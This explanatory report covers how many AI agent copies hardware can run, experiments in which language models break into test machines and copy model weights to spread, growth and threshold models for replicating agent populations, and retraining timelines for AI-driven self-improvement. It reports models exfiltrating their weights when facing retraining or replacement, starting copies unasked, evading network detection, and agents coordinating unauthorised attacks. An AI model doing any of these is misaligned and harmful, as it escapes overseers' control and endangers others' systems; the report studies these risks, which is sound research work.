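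Comparing these numbers with the 7 million from 2025 does not give a growth rate. The earlier figure was for one company's existing chips and tried to allow for how much a model accomplishes with each token. Li and Bye count hours worldwide, on three years of chip production, including some chips that had not yet been made. They also assume that all of these chips run agents, though they note that delays in building data centres could delay the use of some.

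### From training a model to running copies of it

Well before these estimates, Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay that whoever trained the first human-level AI system could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The chips used to train a model remain available afterward, and running a model takes far less computation than training it.

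Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, because the algorithm must both run the model and work out how to adjust every weight. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it generates. The computation that trained a model on D tokens can therefore generate about 3 × D tokens, regardless of the model's size.

If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, the same cluster could in principle generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5.2 million per second. That is enough to run 520,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation to estimate 300,000 copies for GPT-4. Given the token requirements from METR's tests, this cluster would match between 56,000 and 560,000 human workers on tasks the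 model can do.

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that soon after AI systems can take over AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The human group is fairly small, since Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier laboratories at around 10,000.

Epoch AI assumes that models run at 5 to 30% of a chip's rated speed, while Dean's figures for training use 40%. Using Epoch AI's range instead would cut the number of copies by between a quarter and seven eighths. Counting operations alone also overstates how many copies the cluster can run, because memory often runs out first. In Dean's example, a hypothetical 2027 chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes and other uses take 1.8, leaving 11 for the saved state of conversations. At an average of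 20,000 tokens, each conversation needs about 25 gigabytes, so one chip can hold 440 of them.

Agents often carry much more context than that. With the 262,000 tokens in Epoch AI's index, the same chip could hold only about 33 conversations. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens used by agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from text they had already processed. Storing that text saves computation but uses memory.

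The number of copies a given model can run on a given set of chips also depends on how fast the operator wants each copy to run. In Dean's example, a thousand chips with 440 conversations each run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the operator spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and gives it only ten conversations, the same hardware runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

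Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a developer probably wouldn't train an AI researcher and then turn the whole cluster over to millions of copies of it, because most computing power goes to paying customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research, including training, according to Epoch AI. Demand also leaves little spare capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about 10-fold.

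This objection is a good reason not to assume that a developer will use every chip for its own research. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer copies, since an agent working for a customer is also a copy. A developer whose copies earned more than their chips cost could also rent more hardware, at least until it had outbid everyone else. A lack of customers might limit the number of copies more than a lack of hardware. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the hardware in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

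Each additional copy may also contribute less to research than the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling every input to the production of goods at least doubles output, because one can always do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research might not double its output, because two teams might make the same discovery, and the second version of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Copies of one model seem especially likely to duplicate each other's work, since they share the same weights and may favour the same ideas, although different instructions can lead them to explore different ones.

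Work that must happen in sequence also limits how much extra copies can help. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster than one copy could. Separate customer requests can be divided among copies almost perfectly. Research also needs chips for experiments, and Dean expected a leading company in 2027 to use only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, which he thought would still support 300,000 to 600,000 copies.

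### Large fleets, and why agents are not instances

Known fleets working on a single task are much smaller than these totals. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. That is almost 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works full-time in ten years. Crawley and Tanaka cite a larger fleet of approximately 10,000 concurrent agents that OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

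Neither fleet comes near the hardware ceiling. Even if each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had its own GB300, the fleet would need about 25,000 H100 equivalents of raw computing power, less than 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. These fleets show that developers can coordinate thousands of agents on one job, but they don't show whether millions would be useful. The fleet sizes also exclude the agents that customers were running at the same time.

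Neither number shows how many instances were running. Dean counts copies by multiplying the number of instances by the average number of conversations each one handles, so his 440,000 copies are only 1,000 instances.

The number of agents that can run at once depends heavily on the type of chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results from a benchmark of concurrent agents, where a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4. According to Forkast, the benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at a set speed, from 20 tokens per second in the slowest tier to 180 in the fastest. The count would fall if users wanted faster answers.

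If each instance used four GB300s, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed, it would serve 230 agents at 57.5 per GPU, and a fleet of 10,000 agents would need about 44 instances. On H200s, with eight GPUs per instance and 1.4 agents per GPU, the same fleet would need about 900. OpenAI's model may be much more demanding to run than the one in Nvidia's benchmark, so its real number of instances could be well outside this range.

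## Tests of models that copy themselves

Several open-weight models can now copy themselves onto machines that researchers have set up for testing, and success rates rose steeply between 2025 and 2026. Copying this way takes far longer than it takes a company's own software to start a model. In a test published in May 2026, one model needed about 54 minutes per machine, and it failed in two of every three attempts to make a first copy. None of these tests used ordinary machines belonging to strangers.

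### Early tests and their conflicting verdicts

Researchers at Fudan University reported successful self-replication as early as December 2024. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, they put two open-weight models in a harness and told them to replicate. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the agents often found a way to continue, for instance by restarting the machine. In March 2025 the same group, Pan and colleagues, published a larger experiment in which 11 of 32 systems succeeded. Many later studies cite its definition of self-replication. The group concluded that AI had crossed a red line.

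The UK's AI Security Institute reached a less alarming conclusion in 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks they built, grouped into 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, starting the model on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Black and colleagues still found no credible threat of self-replication at that time, but noted that the models were improving quickly.

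These verdicts are about different tasks. The Fudan agents already had their own weights and access to the destination, so they had to do little more than start a model on new hardware. An agent that escaped from a developer would have to succeed in all four domains. RepliBench scored its tasks separately, so its results don't show whether any model would complete the whole sequence. If a model had an independent 50% chance in each domain, it would succeed in all four about 6% of the time.

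The evaluation group METR uses a similarly strict standard, which it calls autonomous replication and adaptation. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* says the Fudan system did not technically meet this standard, although it copied its weights and harness and adjusted its plans after errors. The essay suggests asking which of several red lines a system has crossed. On that view, the Fudan researchers and the UK institute were both right, because some models could copy themselves when given a machine, but no model the UK institute tested looked able to get one for itself.

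### Breaking in and copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the Palisade Research study, tested whether an agent could both break into a machine and set up a model there, abilities that earlier tests had measured separately. The researchers ran more than 1,000 trials. In the basic set-up, the agent worked in one container on a GPU server, and the target was a second container on an isolated network. The target ran a web application with a single planted weakness and no other defences. The agent was given one prompt, with instructions to break in and deploy a complete copy of a model and its harness, and received no human help after that. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

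| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies / trials without a refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 85 | 0% |
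| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. The researchers instead gave them the files of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to install. By Pan and colleagues' definition, only three of the Qwen models self-replicated, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time. Palisade included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. That is a reasonable way to estimate the skills involved, but the 81% figure is not evidence about whether Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

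With 36 trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and about 2% to 18% for Opus 4. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement between the two models, released nine months apart, is unlikely to be due to chance. The tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 is less informative, because either model's true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

Nearly all of that improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its trials, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. But Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 trials and got the copy answering in 2. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 and got the copy answering in 6, while Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 and got the copy answering in 29. Against such an easy target, the newer models' advantage was in ordinary systems work, such as moving very large files and getting an inference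 engine to start.

The Qwen models failed at other points. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 30 trials but launched the subagent meant to do the copying in only 15 of them. Every time it transferred the weights, the copy worked. Palisade attributes most failures after the subagent's launch to full context windows and transfers that timed out. It did not tune the harness or the models for the task, and doing so might raise the success rates.

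All of these percentages exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 trials against the first target, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7% and 15%, and the rate for Opus 4.6 falls to about 72%. Excluding refusals is right when measuring ability, and it matters little for open-weight models used by an attacker, who can retrain them to stop refusing.

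Palisade then tested whether the copies could make copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of trials succeeded against the first target, 9% of trials starting from a copy succeeded against a second, and 6% succeeded at the third step. The target at each step had a different vulnerability, so the falling rate does not show that later copies were worse. Copying does not degrade the weights, although a copy can inherit a badly configured harness.

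In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine. It copied itself to the second machine and launched the copy, which did the same on the third, and the copy there did the same on the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers had arranged for the next target to appear under the same name each time, so no copy had to search for one. If each step succeeded as often as this model's first-target trials, a chain of three would work about once in 27 attempts. The completed chain shows that copies can keep replicating without help, but a success rate can't be estimated from one run.

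### Small models on cheap devices

Every machine in Palisade's tests had data-centre GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could spread across household devices instead. Their study, which Anthropic published on 12 October, concerns open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters.

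Such devices can only just run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers split Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, none of which had enough memory for the whole model. The researchers, not the model, did the splitting. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, a model that used as many tokens as GPT-5 did in METR's tests would need between three days and a month for a software task that takes a person an hour.

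Small models did well at setting up other models on unfamiliar hardware, the task at which ordinary malware is least flexible. Qwen3.5-9B got Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of nine types of hardware, including Macs, gaming graphics cards and a small Nvidia circuit board. When each generation left debugging notes for the next, the success rate at this task rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. The weights never changed, so the improvement came only from the notes.

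No model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed the whole process. These smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the process in a simplified test. The researchers put it on one machine in a network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, and told it to spread. It reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the fifth.

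GLM-5.2 spread a model with 8 billion parameters, not itself. Palisade's Claude trials made the same substitution, but here the installed copies probably could not have continued without GLM-5.2, because small models could not yet complete the process. The devices were also imitations, and the researchers had left them open to anyone on the network.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. The first prediction is a fairly ordinary extrapolation, but the second also depends on how much harder real devices are than the simplified ones in the study, which did not measure that difference.

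*Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, reports that setting up a new copy would take 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. If every copy made one more copy in that time and never failed, the number of copies would double every one to six days. Failures and losses would slow this growth.

Even a very large population of this kind would do little work. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of mostly cheap TV boxes and routers, once included more than two million devices. At 15 devices per copy, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100 GPUs, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI has. The main worry is that nobody could switch off all the copies from one place.

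### Whether agents copy themselves unasked

The agents in all of these tests were told to replicate. In a 2025 study, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory looked for copying without such an instruction. They gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share the work of running containers. According to Palisade's summary, more than half of the models tried to replicate when under operational pressure. The laboratory's later report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, treats self-replication as one of five main risks and uses similar pressures.

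This is weak evidence of a drive to survive. An agent that manages a service under heavy load is supposed to start more instances, so the result depends on how many copies researchers count as too many. The agents also already controlled the machines they used. Still, an agent that starts far more copies than its task needs would be a problem for its operator, whatever the cause. This kind of failure seems more likely in everyday use than a planned escape.

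In other experiments, models tried to move their weights, but under quite specific conditions. In one that Palisade cites, Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes did the same when told that a new model would replace them. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the models' success rate at replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

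### What security experts dispute

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, accepts that Palisade's experiment was probably the first of its kind. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and notes that the researchers planted the weaknesses themselves. He thinks that even moderate monitoring in a real company would make the results look much less frightening. Palisade largely concedes this. In its paper, it lists the missing defences and says that finding reachable, poorly protected machines with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. It presents the copying as its main contribution, and argues that models are getting better at break-ins anyway.

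O'Reilly also objects that an attacker who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Copying Qwen3.5-122B, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, would fill a 1-gigabit connection for 16 minutes. Watkins, an expert interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, adds that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos currently needs too much hardware to spread this way, and worries more about human attackers.

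Palisade replies that companies that work with AI routinely move large model files and start inference servers, so neither would necessarily stand out. The agents also used several transfer methods and configured each copy differently, which leaves no fixed pattern to look for. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time to detect an intrusion is ten days. That median covers intrusions in general, however, and few of those involve a transfer this large. The argument about routine traffic applies only to organisations that have such traffic. Those are the organisations with the GPUs, which strengthens the argument, but it does not cover a model that has to cross many ordinary networks to find them.

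Smaller models would be harder to detect but would still leave traces. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, the Anthropic researchers expect multi-gigabyte downloads and unusual traffic between infected devices, and say that a replicator must spread more slowly to avoid detection. A household is less likely than a company to be watching for such downloads or traffic.

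Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, makes a harsher criticism of the Anthropic study. Nolan quotes him as saying that the researchers "engineered" the experiment to succeed, because their own software launched the agents, they instructed the agents to spread, and the target machines required no login. The instruction is a fair objection to any claim about rogue AI, but it matters less if the fear is that a person will release such a system deliberately, since that person would give the same instruction. The missing login is more realistic than it sounds, since some cheap TV boxes are sold with similarly weak protection. Kurtzer's strongest criticism is that the experiment failed to demonstrate its headline claim, which is about doing without a data centre. The only complete run used a larger model on cloud computers.

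### From success rates to a doubling time

A high success rate does not by itself mean that a population of copies will grow, because owners and defenders also remove copies. Crawley and Tanaka combine both effects in one equation. Let q be the probability that an attempt succeeds, κ (kappa) the average number of new units a success adds, μ (mu) the fraction of existing units lost during one attempt, and τ (tau) the length of an attempt. If every unit works independently, the population grows at the rate

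(κ × q − μ) / τ

When this rate is positive, the population grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.693 × τ / (κ × q − μ), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. When the rate is negative, the population shrinks.

Suppose each success adds one copy, 33% of attempts succeed, 10% of copies disappear per attempt, and an attempt takes one day. The growth rate is 0.33 − 0.10 = 0.23 per day, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.23, or about three days. The population stays constant when the success rate q equals μ / κ, which is 10% here. The next table uses success rates from Palisade's trials and keeps the other numbers fixed.

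| Success rate | Growth rate per day | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | −0.04 | Halves about every 17 days |
| 19% | 0.09 | Doubles about every 8 days |
| 33% | 0.23 | Doubles about every 3 days |
| 81% | 0.71 | Doubles about once a day |

These illustrations are not forecasts, because Palisade gave its agents a target machine with suitable GPUs and a planted weakness. A copy on the open internet would have to find its own targets, so each attempt could take much longer and be far less likely to succeed.

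Shorter attempts allow more attempts per day and give defenders less time to remove copies during each one. If defenders remove 10% of copies a day, they remove only about 0.4% an hour. With one-hour attempts and the same 33% success rate, the doubling time would be about two hours. With five-day attempts, about 41% of copies would disappear during each attempt, more than the 33% that successes add, and the population would die out. This weakens the case that slow replicators on household devices would be hard to stamp out. That would be true if device owners rarely noticed or reset anything, but if each copy took a few days to make, even modest clean-up could remove copies faster than they were added.

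The equation describes averages, which can mislead when there are only a few copies. If additions and losses happen at random at the rates in the three-day example, a population that starts from a single copy has about a 30% chance of dying out before it gets established. The equation also assumes that new machines never run short, which can mislead when there are many copies.

### Why a large group might grow when a small one shrinks

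In the first version of the model, the number of copies has no effect on whether the population grows, because a thousand copies make a thousand times as many attempts as one copy and suffer a thousand times as many losses. Crawley and Tanaka then let the copies share discoveries and divide up the search for a way to gain resources. The probability of success now depends on the population size, N, so they replace q with p(N).

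They assume that every doubling of the population removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure. A parameter β (beta), the collaboration gain, sets the size of that fraction. If tests on a reference group of N_ref units gave a success probability of p_ref, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

The population stays the same size when p(N) equals μ / κ. A smaller population shrinks and a larger one grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who showed with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups than alone.

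In the paper's worked example, a laboratory tests a group of 16 agents and finds a success probability of 10%, but the group needs 20% to maintain its size. The group would shrink, and the laboratory might conclude that the model is safe in this respect. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group removes about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure. The chance of failure has to fall from 90% to 80%, which takes just under five doublings, so the group would break even at about 463 agents.

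That threshold is very sensitive to β. It would drop to about 86 agents if β were twice as large and rise to about 13,400 if β were half as large. Nobody has measured β for this task, so the model cannot yet be used to determine whether any existing group of agents is near its threshold, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim otherwise.

The threshold also depends on how much a joint success adds. In the model, each success adds κ new units for every existing member, as if one discovery opened the way for all of them. That could be true of a weakness that many machines share. But if a success opened up only a single server, the gain per member would shrink as the group grew, and a large group could do worse than a small one. Larger groups may also attract more attention from defenders, whereas the model keeps the loss fraction constant. The paper mentions that both assumptions could be relaxed.

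Some evidence suggests that larger groups of agents do better. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. They also describe an incident at OpenAI in which agents set up a message board on internal systems and used it to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations. Neither shows how well a group can add new members.

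They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and re-estimate the threshold for each new model, since more capable agents would need a smaller group to start growing. OpenAI has published results on security tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents, while its Navier–Stokes fleet had roughly 10,000.

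## How long it takes to train an improved successor

Anthropic and OpenAI release an improved model roughly every two months, although the main training run for a new model alone takes several months. They do this by working on several models at once and by training existing weights further instead of training from scratch. How fast AI could speed up its own development depends partly on how often a developer has to train from scratch and how many chips it can spare for this work.

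### From research to release

Work on a new model begins with research, in which staff, and increasingly AI agents, test ideas on small models and choose the data, architecture and training method. The main training run comes next, followed by post-training, testing and release. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes the main run as creating a model's abilities and the later steps as drawing them out.

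One model has to go through most of these stages in order, but a company can have different models at different stages. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a blog post from September 2026, describes the usual arrangement, in which one team supervises a main run lasting several months while other teams keep improving the last finished base model. A developer may post-train and release an unfinished version from the current run once it is better than the finished version from the previous run. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

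Because of this overlap, the interval between releases can be much shorter than the time needed to make a model. If every model takes six months and a company starts a new one every two months, it always has three in progress and releases one every two months. The six months matter more for recursive self-improvement, since a model cannot help build its successor before it exists. But it can help before its release, because developers can use it internally while they test it.

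Post-training and final testing can be fairly quick. OpenAI had reportedly finished pre-training a model code-named Spud by late March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. It released the model as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about a month later.

Safety work can add to the wait. Anthropic gave a few companies access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class available to the public, with added safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a weaker model.

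### Starting again, training further, or changing the harness

A developer can improve an AI system without a new main run, and often without any training.

| Method | What changes | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | All of the weights are new | Several months for the main run, plus at least a few weeks of post-training and testing |
| Further training | Existing weights, adjusted | A few weeks to about three months between releases |
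| Better harness | Only the software around the model | As long as it takes to write and test the software, often days |

These times exclude the research done before training, which may take longer than the training itself. The times for further training come from release dates, so they may understate how long the work took if teams developed several versions at once.

A better harness can improve a model's performance on some tasks as much as a lot of extra training, but it does not produce a successor because the weights stay the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis which found that a single improvement in fine-tuning, prompting or the harness often helped as much on particular tasks as training the model with five times the computing power. An operator can apply a new prompt or tool to models already in use, so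 these gains come almost immediately.

Even distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, takes time. In July 2026 a White House adviser said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute replied that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, which he thought was too little time to collect its outputs, train a model on them and release the result.

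### Release dates and main runs

The table lists releases from two model series. The intervals for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex each cover two releases, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 came in between.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
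| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 112 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |

The first four Opus dates come from Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and the last is in Anthropic's release notes. Over the whole period, Anthropic released a new Opus every 71 days on average, and OpenAI released a new GPT-5 model every 52 days. Anthropic followed Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in September and, in its more capable Mythos line, released Mythos 5.2 in November. Google was even faster for a while, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's blog post *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Models released that close together seem more likely to share a main training run than to have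 one each.

Developers seldom disclose which models share a main run, but outsiders can estimate this. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* gave each model multiple-choice questions about dated events and looked for the date after which its answers got worse. That date was about the same, in late December 2025, for all the Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards, so they probably share one main run. They include Opus 5, although Anthropic gives its cutoff as May 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have produced several successors, released over at least three months, from a single run.

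For OpenAI, the same test suggests that GPT-5.6 came from a different main run than GPT-5.5, with data ending in late February 2026. The post takes this as roughly when the run finished. But OpenAI reportedly finished pre-training GPT-5.5 in late March, and it would be odd for the later model's run to have finished first. More likely, GPT-5.6's training continued for some time after the last data was collected. The test is therefore better for telling which models share a run than for dating the end of one.

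OpenAI has also published a direct measure of its base models, called log-perplexity. The company tests a model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower value means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model that solved open problems in mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

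The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's base model scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4's had almost three years earlier, but that scores improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. This suggests that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI could still have trained a new base model that was cheaper to run but no better at prediction, so similar scores do not prove that the models share weights. Toby Ord, a researcher thezvi cites, worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

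In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its base models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, but its explanation covers only pre-training.

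### How long the main run takes

In March 2025, Forethought put the training time of a leading model at about three months. Runs have probably become longer since then. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 large language models released after 2020, each among the five largest when it was published. Extrapolating that trend from three months in early 2025, training would take a little over five months at the end of 2026. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, however, Epoch AI found slower growth, by a factor of about 1.2 a year.

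Beyond a certain length, a longer run gives a worse model. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more days, but commits it to older algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length L that ends on that date is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run, L, is 1/g, where g is the combined rate at which algorithms and computing power per dollar improve. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and computing power per dollar 1.35-fold, a combined 4.05-fold. The rate g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4 per year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI publishes the same figure, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and expects leading developers to reach this limit around 2027.

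The formula also implies that the best length for a training run gets shorter as progress speeds up. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, it would fall to about six weeks.

More efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training method that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $0.5 million. With a tenfold cut in computation, a developer could repeat a 100-day run in ten days on the same chips. So far, developers have mostly used such gains to make better models. Training runs got longer even as algorithms improved about threefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate.

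Delays to a main run can last as long as the interval between ordinary releases. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay holds back the new base model, but the company can still train its existing weights further. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, which is about a fifth of the average interval between its Opus releases.

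### What retraining does to a feedback loop

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over all AI research and improve AI software faster and faster, even without more chips. Each improved system would do better research and so produce the next improvement sooner. This loop might never start if every improvement needed a training run of several months.

Tom Davidson examined the objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He measures progress in software doublings, each of which lets the same chips do twice as much. Ignoring retraining, he estimates that software must double about five times before the pace of progress itself doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. It takes more than one doubling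 because researchers find the easiest improvements first, leaving harder problems for better AI researchers.

With retraining, each cycle consists of improving the software and then training a model with it. Suppose the software research takes twelve months and the training takes three. If the research takes only six months after five software doublings, but training still takes three, the cycle has shortened from fifteen months to nine. To halve the original cycle to seven and a half months, the developer must also halve the training time.

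One more doubling of software efficiency lets a developer train an equally good model with half the computation, in half the time, although developers would normally use it to train a better model with the same amount of computation. Five doublings halve the research time and a sixth halves the training time, so the pace doubles after about six.

The effect on the total time is easy to calculate. Let T be the time one software doubling takes at the starting pace, and n the number of doublings needed to double the pace. After x doublings, the next one takes T × 2^(−x/n). These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

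T × n / ln 2

In reality, progress would reach some limit before then. The total time is proportional to the number of doublings needed to double the pace of progress, so if retraining raises that number from five to six, the process takes only 20% longer, as Davidson also finds. The delay is larger where progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two, and the whole process would take twice as long.

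### The simulation

Davidson also simulated a less gradual case, in which a company has just used 10^29 operations over 100 days to train the first AI system that can do all AI research. The company then redirects all the chips used for training to improving the system. Half run research and half continuously retrain the system. In the comparison case, every improvement takes effect at once and all of the chips do research. Software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025.

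The results show how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

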